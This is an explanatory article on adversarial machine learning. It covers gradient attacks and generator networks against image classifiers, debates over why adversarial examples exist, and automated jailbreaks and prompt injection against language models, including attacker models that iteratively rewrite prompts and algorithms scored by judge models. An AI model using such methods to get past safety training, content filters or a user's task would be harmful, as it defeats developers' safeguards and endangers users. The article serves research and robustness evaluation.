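# Neural networks used to attack other neural networks: adversarial examples and automated jailbreaks

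## What an attack by one network on another consists of

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on a body of examples. A network that does well on average can still fail badly on some inputs, and a systematic search can often find them. Adversarial machine learning studies these failures, how attackers find them and how developers might prevent them. Other neural networks now do much of the searching. They supply the calculations that show which pixels to change, play game after game against a fixed opponent, or rewrite a prompt until a chatbot gives an answer that its developer trained it to withhold. The network under attack is the target model, and a network that produces the attacking inputs is an attacker model. Attackers can also tamper with a network's training data,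 but that is a separate branch of the field. The attacks described here change only the target's inputs and leave its weights unchanged.

### Classifiers and gradients

The simplest target is a classifier, which takes an input such as the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It first computes scores, and with only two labels a single score is enough. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes attacks on malicious PDF detectors that used a single score. They labelled a file legitimate if its score was below zero and malicious otherwise. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the scores are. It is low when the classifier is confident and right, and high when it is confident and wrong.

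Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, using the gradient of the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute a slope for each pixel of the input. These slopes show which small changes to the image would raise the classifier's loss most. A gradient attack is roughly the training procedure, but it changes the input instead of the weights and aims to raise the loss.

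### Language models, safety training and filters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. In that sense a language model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it has gradients like any other classifier. The difficulty for an attacker is that text is discrete. A pixel's brightness can change very slightly, but there are no intermediate values between one token and another. Small changes of wording can also shift a model's behaviour by large and unpredictable amounts, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out.

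*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token from a huge quantity of internet text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Safety training, which is part of the later stages, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It curbs capabilities learned in pre-training but does not necessarily remove them, so an attacker who gets past the refusal may well find them intact.

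Many developers add a content filter, a separate classifier that reads the user's message, the model's answer or both. When it flags something, the system returns a stock refusal instead. One example is GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that takes a written safety policy and a message and classifies the message as safe or unsafe. It was a target in *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents invent attack algorithms. With a filter in place, the attacker has to beat two networks with one input, which is harder, but the filter is also a neural network and has the same kinds of weaknesses.

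### A wrong label, a broken rule, a hijacked task

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" so that a model gives a confident wrong answer. "Worst-case" matters because networks cope rather well with random perturbations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed this on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes chosen to cause errors, averaging about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

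There are two common ways to make the definition exact. Write *x* for the original image, *r* for the change and *f* for the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest *r* that keeps every pixel within its permitted range and makes *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, where *l* is a wrong label the attacker chooses. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed the largest change allowed and minimized the detector's score within that limit, because a file that barely evades the detector is caught again as soon as the defender moves the threshold slightly. The limit is called the perturbation budget and is now usually written epsilon. How changes should be measured and which ones are possible depend on the material. For spam, the measure might be the number of words changed. In a PDF, an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any.

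A jailbreak makes a language model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. It does not have to resemble a harmless original, so it can be a page of fiction or a string of gibberish. There is also no correct label to check the answer against, so a judge, either a person or another model, has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Nasr and colleagues distinguish it from jailbreaking by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, for example by making the assistant leak private data or delete files. People often confuse the two, which led the programmer Simon Willison (2024) to write a post distinguishing them.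 Official terminology does little to clarify the distinction, because Vassilev and colleagues also recognise a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that prompt injection is possible because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, has reliable fixes. The NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have one as complete, because for a model that predicts the next token there is "no inherent distinction between 'data' and 'instruction'" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*). Safety training is also an awkward defence, because sending emails or deleting files is often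 part of the assistant's job, and a request to do so looks harmful only to someone who knows that the user never made it.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient of any value inside the network. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, as does a developer testing its own system. With score-based black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and gets back the probabilities of labels or tokens. These scores show which of two failed inputs came closer. The attacker can't compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final label or text. Refusals then look much alike, so the attacker needs either a judge that can grade how close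 each response came to success or an attack developed on another model.

A surrogate is a network that the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the target to construct the attack. Biggio and colleagues described the procedure for an attacker who knows what kind of classifier the target is and how it represents its inputs, but doesn't have its weights or training data. The attacker collects data similar to the training data, sends it to the target, trains a classifier on the labels the target returns, and uses gradients to attack that classifier. If the result also works on the target, the attack has transferred.

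The three levels are a simplification. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights, and an attacker may know some of these but not others. They are sceptical of attacks advertised as needing no knowledge. Someone attacking a malware detector has to know at least roughly what it examines, because adding code that never runs will do nothing against a detector that monitors the program as it executes.

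Having the weights is not always enough to attack a deployed system. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *All you need to break LLMs is Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that such a system may wrap the model in filters through which no gradient passes. Queries also cost money and attract attention. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known gradient attack on language models uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. On the attacker's own hardware this is only slow, but a company serving the model over the internet could easily notice it. Evaluators still assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, following the convention in computer security that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works.

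### Propose, score, select, update

Most attacks run the same loop, whatever access the attacker has to the target, and Nasr and colleagues divide it into four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the target's response to each, selects the most promising, and updates whatever generated the candidates.

The steps are hard to tell apart in the PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues. Each proposal is one step along the gradient, and the score comes from the detector or a surrogate, with an optional bonus for resembling legitimate files. There is only one candidate, so selection is trivial. If the new point exceeds the budget, the algorithm moves it back within the limit before using it as the next starting point. The loop ends when the score stops improving.

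In the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, which uses no gradients, a language model reads earlier attempts and their scores, then proposes eight new ones. A second model grades the target's responses. The program groups the best attempts by length and diversity, so that one successful style does not crowd out the rest, and draws on them for the next round. In their reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model gets five tries per session and receives the target's output and a score after each. After 32 sessions on a case, the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

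That last difference greatly affects how much computation an attack takes. A loop that updates only the candidate finds one working input and then has to start over for the next case. Updating the attacker's weights takes a lot of computation at first, but the resulting model may then produce further attacks with little. Limbach and colleagues train one attacker on 60 harmful requests and test it on 40 others.

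The score matters at least as much, because if it records only success or failure, a near miss counts the same as a flat refusal, and the search is little better than guessing. Limbach and colleagues use a judge *h* that gives the target's answer *y* to a harmful request *b* a rating between 0 and 1. They define the value of a prompt *p* as the expected rating, E[*h*(*b*, *y*)], over the target's possible answers to *p*. They use an average because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. The rating only approximates real harm, so a search can raise it without breaking the target.

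### Where a learned model fits in

A learned model can occupy several places in this loop:

- **Source of gradients.** The target, or a surrogate for it, supplies the slopes that an ordinary optimisation program follows.
- **Generator.** A network learns to turn an image into an adversarial version of it in one pass, so that most of the searching happens during training.
- **Opponent.** In a game, a network trains by playing against a target whose weights stay fixed. Its attack consists of legal moves that lead to positions the target misplays.
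- **Writer of prompts.** A language model composes the jailbreak or injection in ordinary language and revises it after each failure.
- **Author of the search algorithm.** The agents in *Claudini* write no prompts themselves. They read the code and results of more than 30 existing attacks, program a new one, test it on a fixed computing budget and try again.
- **Judge.** A classifier or language model rates the target's answers, and often the attack has no other score to follow.

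One model can fill several of these roles at once. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's Gopher to write the questions, a chatbot built on Gopher to answer them, and a smaller version of Gopher to judge the answers. They acknowledge that biases in the training data limit both the questioner and the judge.

### From spam filters to chatbots

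People were evading learned classifiers well before deep networks became the target. Spammers misspelled telltale words and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an attached image, and once filters could read text in images, they added random noise. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, studied the problem formally. They showed that a few well-chosen changes could defeat a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli stress this history because many later papers date the field from 2014. In 2013 two groups independently developed attacks that used gradient search. Biggio and colleagues applied it to PDF malware detectors. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade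 a linear detector and that non-linear detectors were also vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues applied gradient search to image networks, coined the term "adversarial example", and found one for every image they tried. Many of these also fooled networks trained on different data.

Language models began to be used as attackers in 2022, when Perez and colleagues had one generate half a million questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies from their chatbot. Two templates for automated jailbreaking followed in 2023. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the target's gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix, and in PAIR one language model keeps rewriting a prompt for another. Neither succeeded as easily as gradient search had on images, and as late as 2025 Nasr and colleagues found automated attacks on language models slow, expensive and routinely worse than skilled people. *Claudini* suggests that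 automated attacks are catching up, at least when the attacker has the model's weights. One algorithm written by its agents succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated method succeeded in 82%. The task was only to make the model output a single fixed word, but the agents had developed the algorithm on other models and had never optimised it for that task.

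## How a network's gradient shows which small changes fool it

The simplest gradient attack uses only the sign of the loss's slope at each pixel. Write *J* for the loss, *x* for the image and *g*ᵢ for the slope at pixel *i*. A small change *r* raises the loss by roughly the sum of *g*ᵢ*r*ᵢ over all the pixels. Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most epsilon (ε). Each term of the sum depends on one pixel only, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance ε, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

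*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*)

Here ∇*J* is the gradient, and the sign function turns each slope in it into +1 or −1. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The method requires one gradient calculation per image. It assumes that the slopes stay constant over the whole distance ε, which is exactly true only when the score is a weighted sum of the inputs.

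Suppose such a classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and gives an image a score of +2. A negative score would mean the other label. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, so all 1,000 reduce it by 3, to −1. If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by 0.003 × √1,000, or about 0.095. Flipping the label would take a shift about 21 times that size.

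The gap widens as inputs are added, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 inputs, the worst-case shift would be 30 and the random shift 0.3. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 colour pixels has 3,072 inputs, so changes too faint to see in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

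The method works on many deep networks even though they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. A budget sixteen times larger helped the attacker very little, probably because the slopes at the original image don't predict the network's behavior well that far away.

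### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, recomputes the slopes as it goes. It takes a step of size α, smaller than ε, then moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and repeats:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₜ)))

Taking many small steps gains nothing on the 1,000-input classifier, because its slopes never change and the steps end where the single large one did. On a deep network, the slopes can change along the way, so the steps can change direction. Experiments commonly use 10 to 100 steps, sometimes from several random starting points, so the attack requires tens or hundreds of gradient calculations per image.

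PGD relies only on the assumption that going uphill from some nearby point leads to a loss about as high as any within the budget. This isn't guaranteed, because the loss has many separate peaks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested the assumption by running the attack from up to 100,000 random starts. The runs ended on different peaks of similar height, with no extreme outliers. The paper therefore proposes PGD as a "universal" attack among those that use only gradients, and PGD has become the usual test. It can still fail to find nearby adversarial examples when a network's gradients are close to zero or misleading.

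### The smallest change that works

Both of these methods fix the budget first and then do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label *t*. For the 1,000-input classifier the answer is just over 0.02 per input. For a deep network no formula gives it, so they minimised a sum of two terms:

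‖*r*‖² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *r*)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty, which is positive while some other label outscores *t* and falls to zero when *t* ties with the highest-scoring other label. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. If *c* is too small, the search leaves the image unchanged and never reaches the label, and if it is too large, the search makes a bigger change than it needs. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest *c* that still succeeds. They also write each pixel as a function that stays between 0 and 1, so that every candidate is a valid image. A variant of the penalty keeps decreasing until *t* leads by a set margin, which makes the network more confident in the wrong label.

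Of the seven penalties tested, the best found changes about a third the size of the worst. The worst was the standard training loss, which earlier attacks had used. When a network is confident, small changes to the image barely change its output probabilities, so the slopes at the original image are tiny, measured at around one millionth. Near the adversarial example they are around one half. A *c* large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large once the search is under way. The best penalty uses the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities, which change much more evenly.

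Carlini and Wagner's attack takes a lot of computation. It tries 20 values of *c* with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image, although 1,000 steps usually come close to the same answer. The attack had a 100% success rate on networks protected by defensive distillation, a retraining method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In one extreme case on ImageNet, changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value was enough to fool the network. The attack gives only an upper limit on how much change a network can withstand, because a better search might find a smaller change that fools it.

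### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes fool deep networks because the networks are nearly linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, and a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs behaves like the worked example. Before 2014, the usual guess was that deep networks are highly non-linear and have pockets of error between the training examples.

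If they are right, the direction of a change should matter more than the exact point it reaches, and it did, since the wrong label persisted over a long unbroken stretch as they increased ε along the attack direction. Strongly non-linear models should also resist attacks better. The one they tried, whose confidence falls with distance from a learned centre, still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. It was also too limited to be much use as a classifier. If adversarial examples instead came from random quirks in individual networks, averaging several networks should help. An ensemble of twelve still had an error rate of 91.1% when they attacked all twelve together, and 87.9% when they attacked just one member.

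Later measurements are harder to reconcile with the linear account. Many networks are made up of exactly linear pieces, and the linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the pieces along given lines and found that the two images lay on different pieces and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction. The paper calls the assumption falsified. That seems right for the strict version, but Carlini and Wagner found that the score of the attacker's chosen label rises almost in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The attack works as long as the score rises nearly linearly overall, which it can do even when the path crosses many short pieces.

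The more serious gap is that near-linearity explains how small effects add up, but not why training produces so many slopes for an attacker to exploit. Several papers look for an explanation in geometry. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one concept. Some proofs show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, even for a perfect classifier, but they assume that data is spread widely over the space of possible inputs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites other proofs that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is concentrated enough. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable may well not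 apply to them.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to indicate the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change allowed to each image. Ears and tails are probably robust features of a cat. Some faint texture might predict the label just as well but indicate the wrong one after a change nobody can see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both kinds of feature.

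Their main experiment began with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used PGD to alter each training image slightly so that the classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then changed its recorded label to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks like unaltered pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network only on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

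The new network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were picked at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the normal data. It should have learned nothing useful if the adversarial changes were meaningless glitches in the first classifier. In a stricter version, the wrong label depended on the true one, so that every cat, for example, was labelled a deer. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same design to five collections of medical images and again finds useful patterns of this kind.

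Critics mainly disputed what the numbers meant. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes might add faint traces of ordinary visible features. A linear model restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label images, so leakage explains some of that result. With the stricter set, the model reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that the result for that set stands.

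Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, labelled them with its mistakes and trained a second network on them. The second network scored 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace's interpretation is that the labels carry information about the first network, which lets the second partly reconstruct it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this description in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but said that it supports their case, since copying a network's features produces a good classifier only if those features are good. The reply is persuasive, but Wallace showed that learning from apparently mislabelled images is less specific to adversarial examples than it first seemed.

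Nakkiran (2019) made the most damaging criticism, at least of the title, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The method adds a term to PGD that rewards changes that fool the target while ten similar networks still give the right answer. It fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples produced the same wrong label in a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with these examples, the new network scored 2.5% on the normal test because it had learned to associate the visible shapes with their wrong labels.

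Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples are features. They added that a new network learns nothing from changes that do not carry over to other networks, as their account would predict. Their reply is weaker where it says that networks trained on their stricter set rely more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's own run with ordinary PGD, that was true under a limit on the total change to the image (33.2% against 27.3%), but the reverse was true under a limit on the change to each pixel (23.7% against 40.4%).

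Later work has mostly tested how far the claim extends. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether these patterns are useful outside ordinary training on labelled images. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), it found that they are shortcuts that help only under supervised objectives. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They trained four more copies of the target from different random starts and checked whether an adversarial change also moved the copies' average output. If it did, they counted the example as exploiting a real pattern in the data, and if not, as a bug in that one network. When the allowed change was very small, many successful attacks were bugs, but past a certain size most exploited patterns in the data. The bugs were also fragile. In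 a set built to fool only the target, ordinary flips, crops and colour shifts restored the right label about 86% of the time, whereas standard PGD examples kept the wrong one about 95% of the time.

Crawford and colleagues also weakened the other half of the original evidence. Ilyas and colleagues had built a "robust" training set, meant to contain only the features that an attack-resistant network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave good resistance. In the replication, a network trained this way classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacks against itself. The "robust" set still contained non-robust features, so removing them from the data is evidently much harder than showing that they exist.

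### Features that share dimensions

A third account concerns how networks represent concepts. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, and a network seems to represent a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but networks appear to represent many more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap normally does little harm because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 irrelevant concepts each overlap with "car" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the reading for "car" goes up by 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied to concepts instead of pixels. On this account, the unwanted slopes arise because the layer has too few dimensions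 to keep all its concepts at right angles.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. They controlled the amount of overlap by changing how often the features were active. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could not control overlap in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they looked for signs of it. PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last layer, as the account predicts. The internal activity of adversarially trained versions was also easier to break down into separate features, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less overlap.

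Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted that if overlap between directions inside a network causes the weakness, those directions should determine the best attack before anyone runs one. In small linear networks, PGD found changes that matched the calculated ones with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the directions stopped overlapping and all 1,000 attacks failed. Attacks carried over between networks 5% of the time when the arrangements of features varied freely, and 98% of the time when the training data forced them to be nearly identical.

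The fit was looser in realistic image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how strongly each attack pushed towards classes not directly involved in it, and compared this with what the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but fell to 0.16 when it had ten, although attacks still succeeded. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a routine training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 because it made the networks use fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

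All three accounts predict that attacks carry over between networks, so this transfer does not help to choose among them. Depending on the account, it happens because networks learn similar weights, pick up the same patterns from the data or arrange their features alike. The relabelling experiment does count against near-linearity as a complete explanation, since that account gives no reason to expect a new network to learn to classify from adversarial changes. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the result, if the changes activate overlapping combinations of useful features.

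Their account is more open to doubt in what it predicts about robust networks. If overlap is the main cause, making a network robust should reduce overlap everywhere and limit how much the network can represent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this by estimating the number of features in networks of different sizes. Adversarial training often reduced the number in small networks but tended to increase it in larger ones. Within a single ResNet-18, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained a great many, which contradicts the simple version of the theory. Both projects had to estimate superposition indirectly, and they used different measures, so part of the disagreement may come from the measurements.

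## Networks trained to generate adversarial images

Gradient search has to start again for every image. An attacker can avoid this by training a generator, which needs only one pass per image once trained. During training, the attacker feeds the generator's altered images to the target, whose weights stay fixed, and passes the gradient back through the target to update the generator's weights instead of the pixels. After many thousands of images, the generator has learned what kinds of change fool this particular target, and it can alter new images without further access to the target.

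### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained each generator *g* to make a classifier *f* give one chosen label *t*. The loss for an image *x* has two parts:

β · *d*(*g*(*x*), *x*) + *d*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *r*(*f*(*x*), *t*))

Here *d* measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. The first part keeps the altered image close to the original, and β sets how much that matters. The second part pulls the target's output probabilities towards *r*, a reranked version of its original output. The reranking raises the probability of *t* to 1.5 times the highest original probability, leaves the other values alone and rescales the list to add up to 1. Aiming for a probability of 1 for *t* and 0 for everything else would require the generator to remove every trace of the original object.

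Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 of being a 3, 0.15 of being an 8 and 0.05 of being a 7, and the attacker wants it classified as a 7. The attacker raises the value for 7 to 1.20, then rescales all three values to sum to 1, which gives target probabilities of about 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The image may still look like a 3, as long as the classifier slightly prefers 7.

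On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten generators, one per digit, against a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. With β at 0.010, the three generator designs they tried made the classifier give the chosen label for 62–69% of digits. Lowering β to 0.001 raised this to 89–96%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. In more than 90% of the successes, the classifier's original answer ranked second, which was the aim of the reranking.

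Baluja and Fischer then trained 20 generators against Inception ResNet v2, at the time a leading ImageNet classifier, using only about 128,000 images for each. Generators that rebuilt the whole picture succeeded on 57–92% of test images, depending on the design and the label. Generators that only added a change to the original did worse, at 0–86%. The two of these that aimed for "volcano" almost never succeeded, even though Baluja and Fischer had used that label to tune the training settings.

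The images also had visible artefacts. Rebuilding smoothed away fine detail, and two of the three rebuilding designs left checkerboard patterns. The generators that added a change put nearly the same pattern on every image, such as part of a soccer ball in a corner, mostly regardless of the image's content. The method didn't set a firm perturbation budget either. A high β penalises large changes but doesn't rule them out for any particular image.

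### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network. Their system, AdvGAN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make realistic images by competing with a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell generated images from real ones. AdvGAN's generator *G* outputs a change, which the system adds to the image. Its loss has three terms:

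*L* = *L*(adv) + α · *L*(GAN) + β · *L*(hinge)

- ***L*(adv)** pushes the target towards the chosen label. It is the penalty that Carlini and Wagner used.
- ***L*(GAN)** is low when the discriminator mistakes the altered image for a real one. The discriminator meanwhile trains to raise it.
- ***L*(hinge)** is max(0, ‖*G*(*x*)‖ − *c*). It is zero while the total change stays below a limit *c*, and grows with any excess.

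On MNIST, the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, and was 86.2% with a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's. The discriminator's purpose is to make the images look real, so it isn't obvious why it should raise the success rate. Against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, AdvGAN succeeded on all 100 photographs tested when each pixel value could change by at most 0.01. Paid participants saw each altered photograph next to its original for two seconds, and picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

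These results required white-box access during training. For a target that they could only query, Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to copy its outputs and attacked the surrogate instead. When the surrogate was trained only on ordinary images, success rates were 31–87% on three MNIST networks and 10% and 13% on two CIFAR-10 networks, because the surrogate had not learned how the target responds to altered images. They therefore alternated between training the generator against the surrogate and retraining the surrogate with the target's outputs for the generator's latest images added to its training data. This raised the rates to 90–94% on MNIST and 79% and 82% on CIFAR-10.

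AdvGAN did much worse against networks hardened by adversarial training, with success rates of 6–19% on MNIST and 14–29% on CIFAR-10. The generator had trained against undefended versions, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better. AdvGAN also took first place in a public contest to attack a hardened MNIST network, which still classified 92.76% of digits correctly under its black-box attack. With white-box access, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%, compared with about 93.7% for projected gradient descent.

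### One pattern for every image

Some of Baluja and Fischer's generators had in effect learned a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the target when added to most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had introduced the idea, with an algorithm that builds the perturbation by combining changes computed for individual images. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues instead trained a generator to produce it. They gave the generator one fixed block of random noise as input and scaled its output down to fit the budget. After training, the attacker can discard the generator and keep only the perturbation.

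The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. The generator's pattern reached 93.9% on the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, compared with 90.3% for the older algorithm. On ResNet-152, it reached only 79.5%, compared with 88.5% for the older algorithm.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators that take each image as input and tailor the change to it. On VGG-16, with changes limited to 10 brightness levels out of 255, the tailored changes fooled the network on 80.8% of images, fewer than the 83.7% fooled by the universal pattern. These generators could have output the universal pattern for every image, so training had evidently not found the best tailored changes. Tailoring did help when the attacker wanted a particular label. Across ten randomly chosen labels, tailored changes succeeded 89.1% of the time on Inception v3, compared with 52.0% for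 universal patterns.

A defender who knows a universal pattern might learn to recognise it. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) introduced a generator that makes a different pattern each time from ten random numbers. Its loss rewards patterns that fool the target and pairs of patterns that lead the target to different outputs on the same image. Average fooling rates on the seven ImageNet networks used in training ranged from 78% to 96%. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020) later reported an average of 93.36% on its training networks, using a loss aimed at the first layer, where different networks tend to compute similar things.

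### When training pays for itself

Early targeted generators could each target only one wrong label, so attacking ImageNet with any label meant training 1,000 of them. Han, Dong and colleagues, in *Once a MAN*, gave the generator the desired label as a second input and assigned a random label to each training image. One generator then covered all 1,000 labels, with a success rate above 98% on the networks it had trained against. Training it took 280,000 steps, compared with the 120 million they calculated for 1,000 separate generators.

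At 32 images per step, 280,000 steps comes to about 9 million images. For a rough comparison, suppose that training costs 9 million forward passes, that an iterative search costs 120 passes per image and that the trained generator costs 1. For *n* images, the generator is cheaper when

9,000,000 + *n* < 120*n*

which is true once *n* exceeds 9,000,000 / 119, or about 75,600 images.

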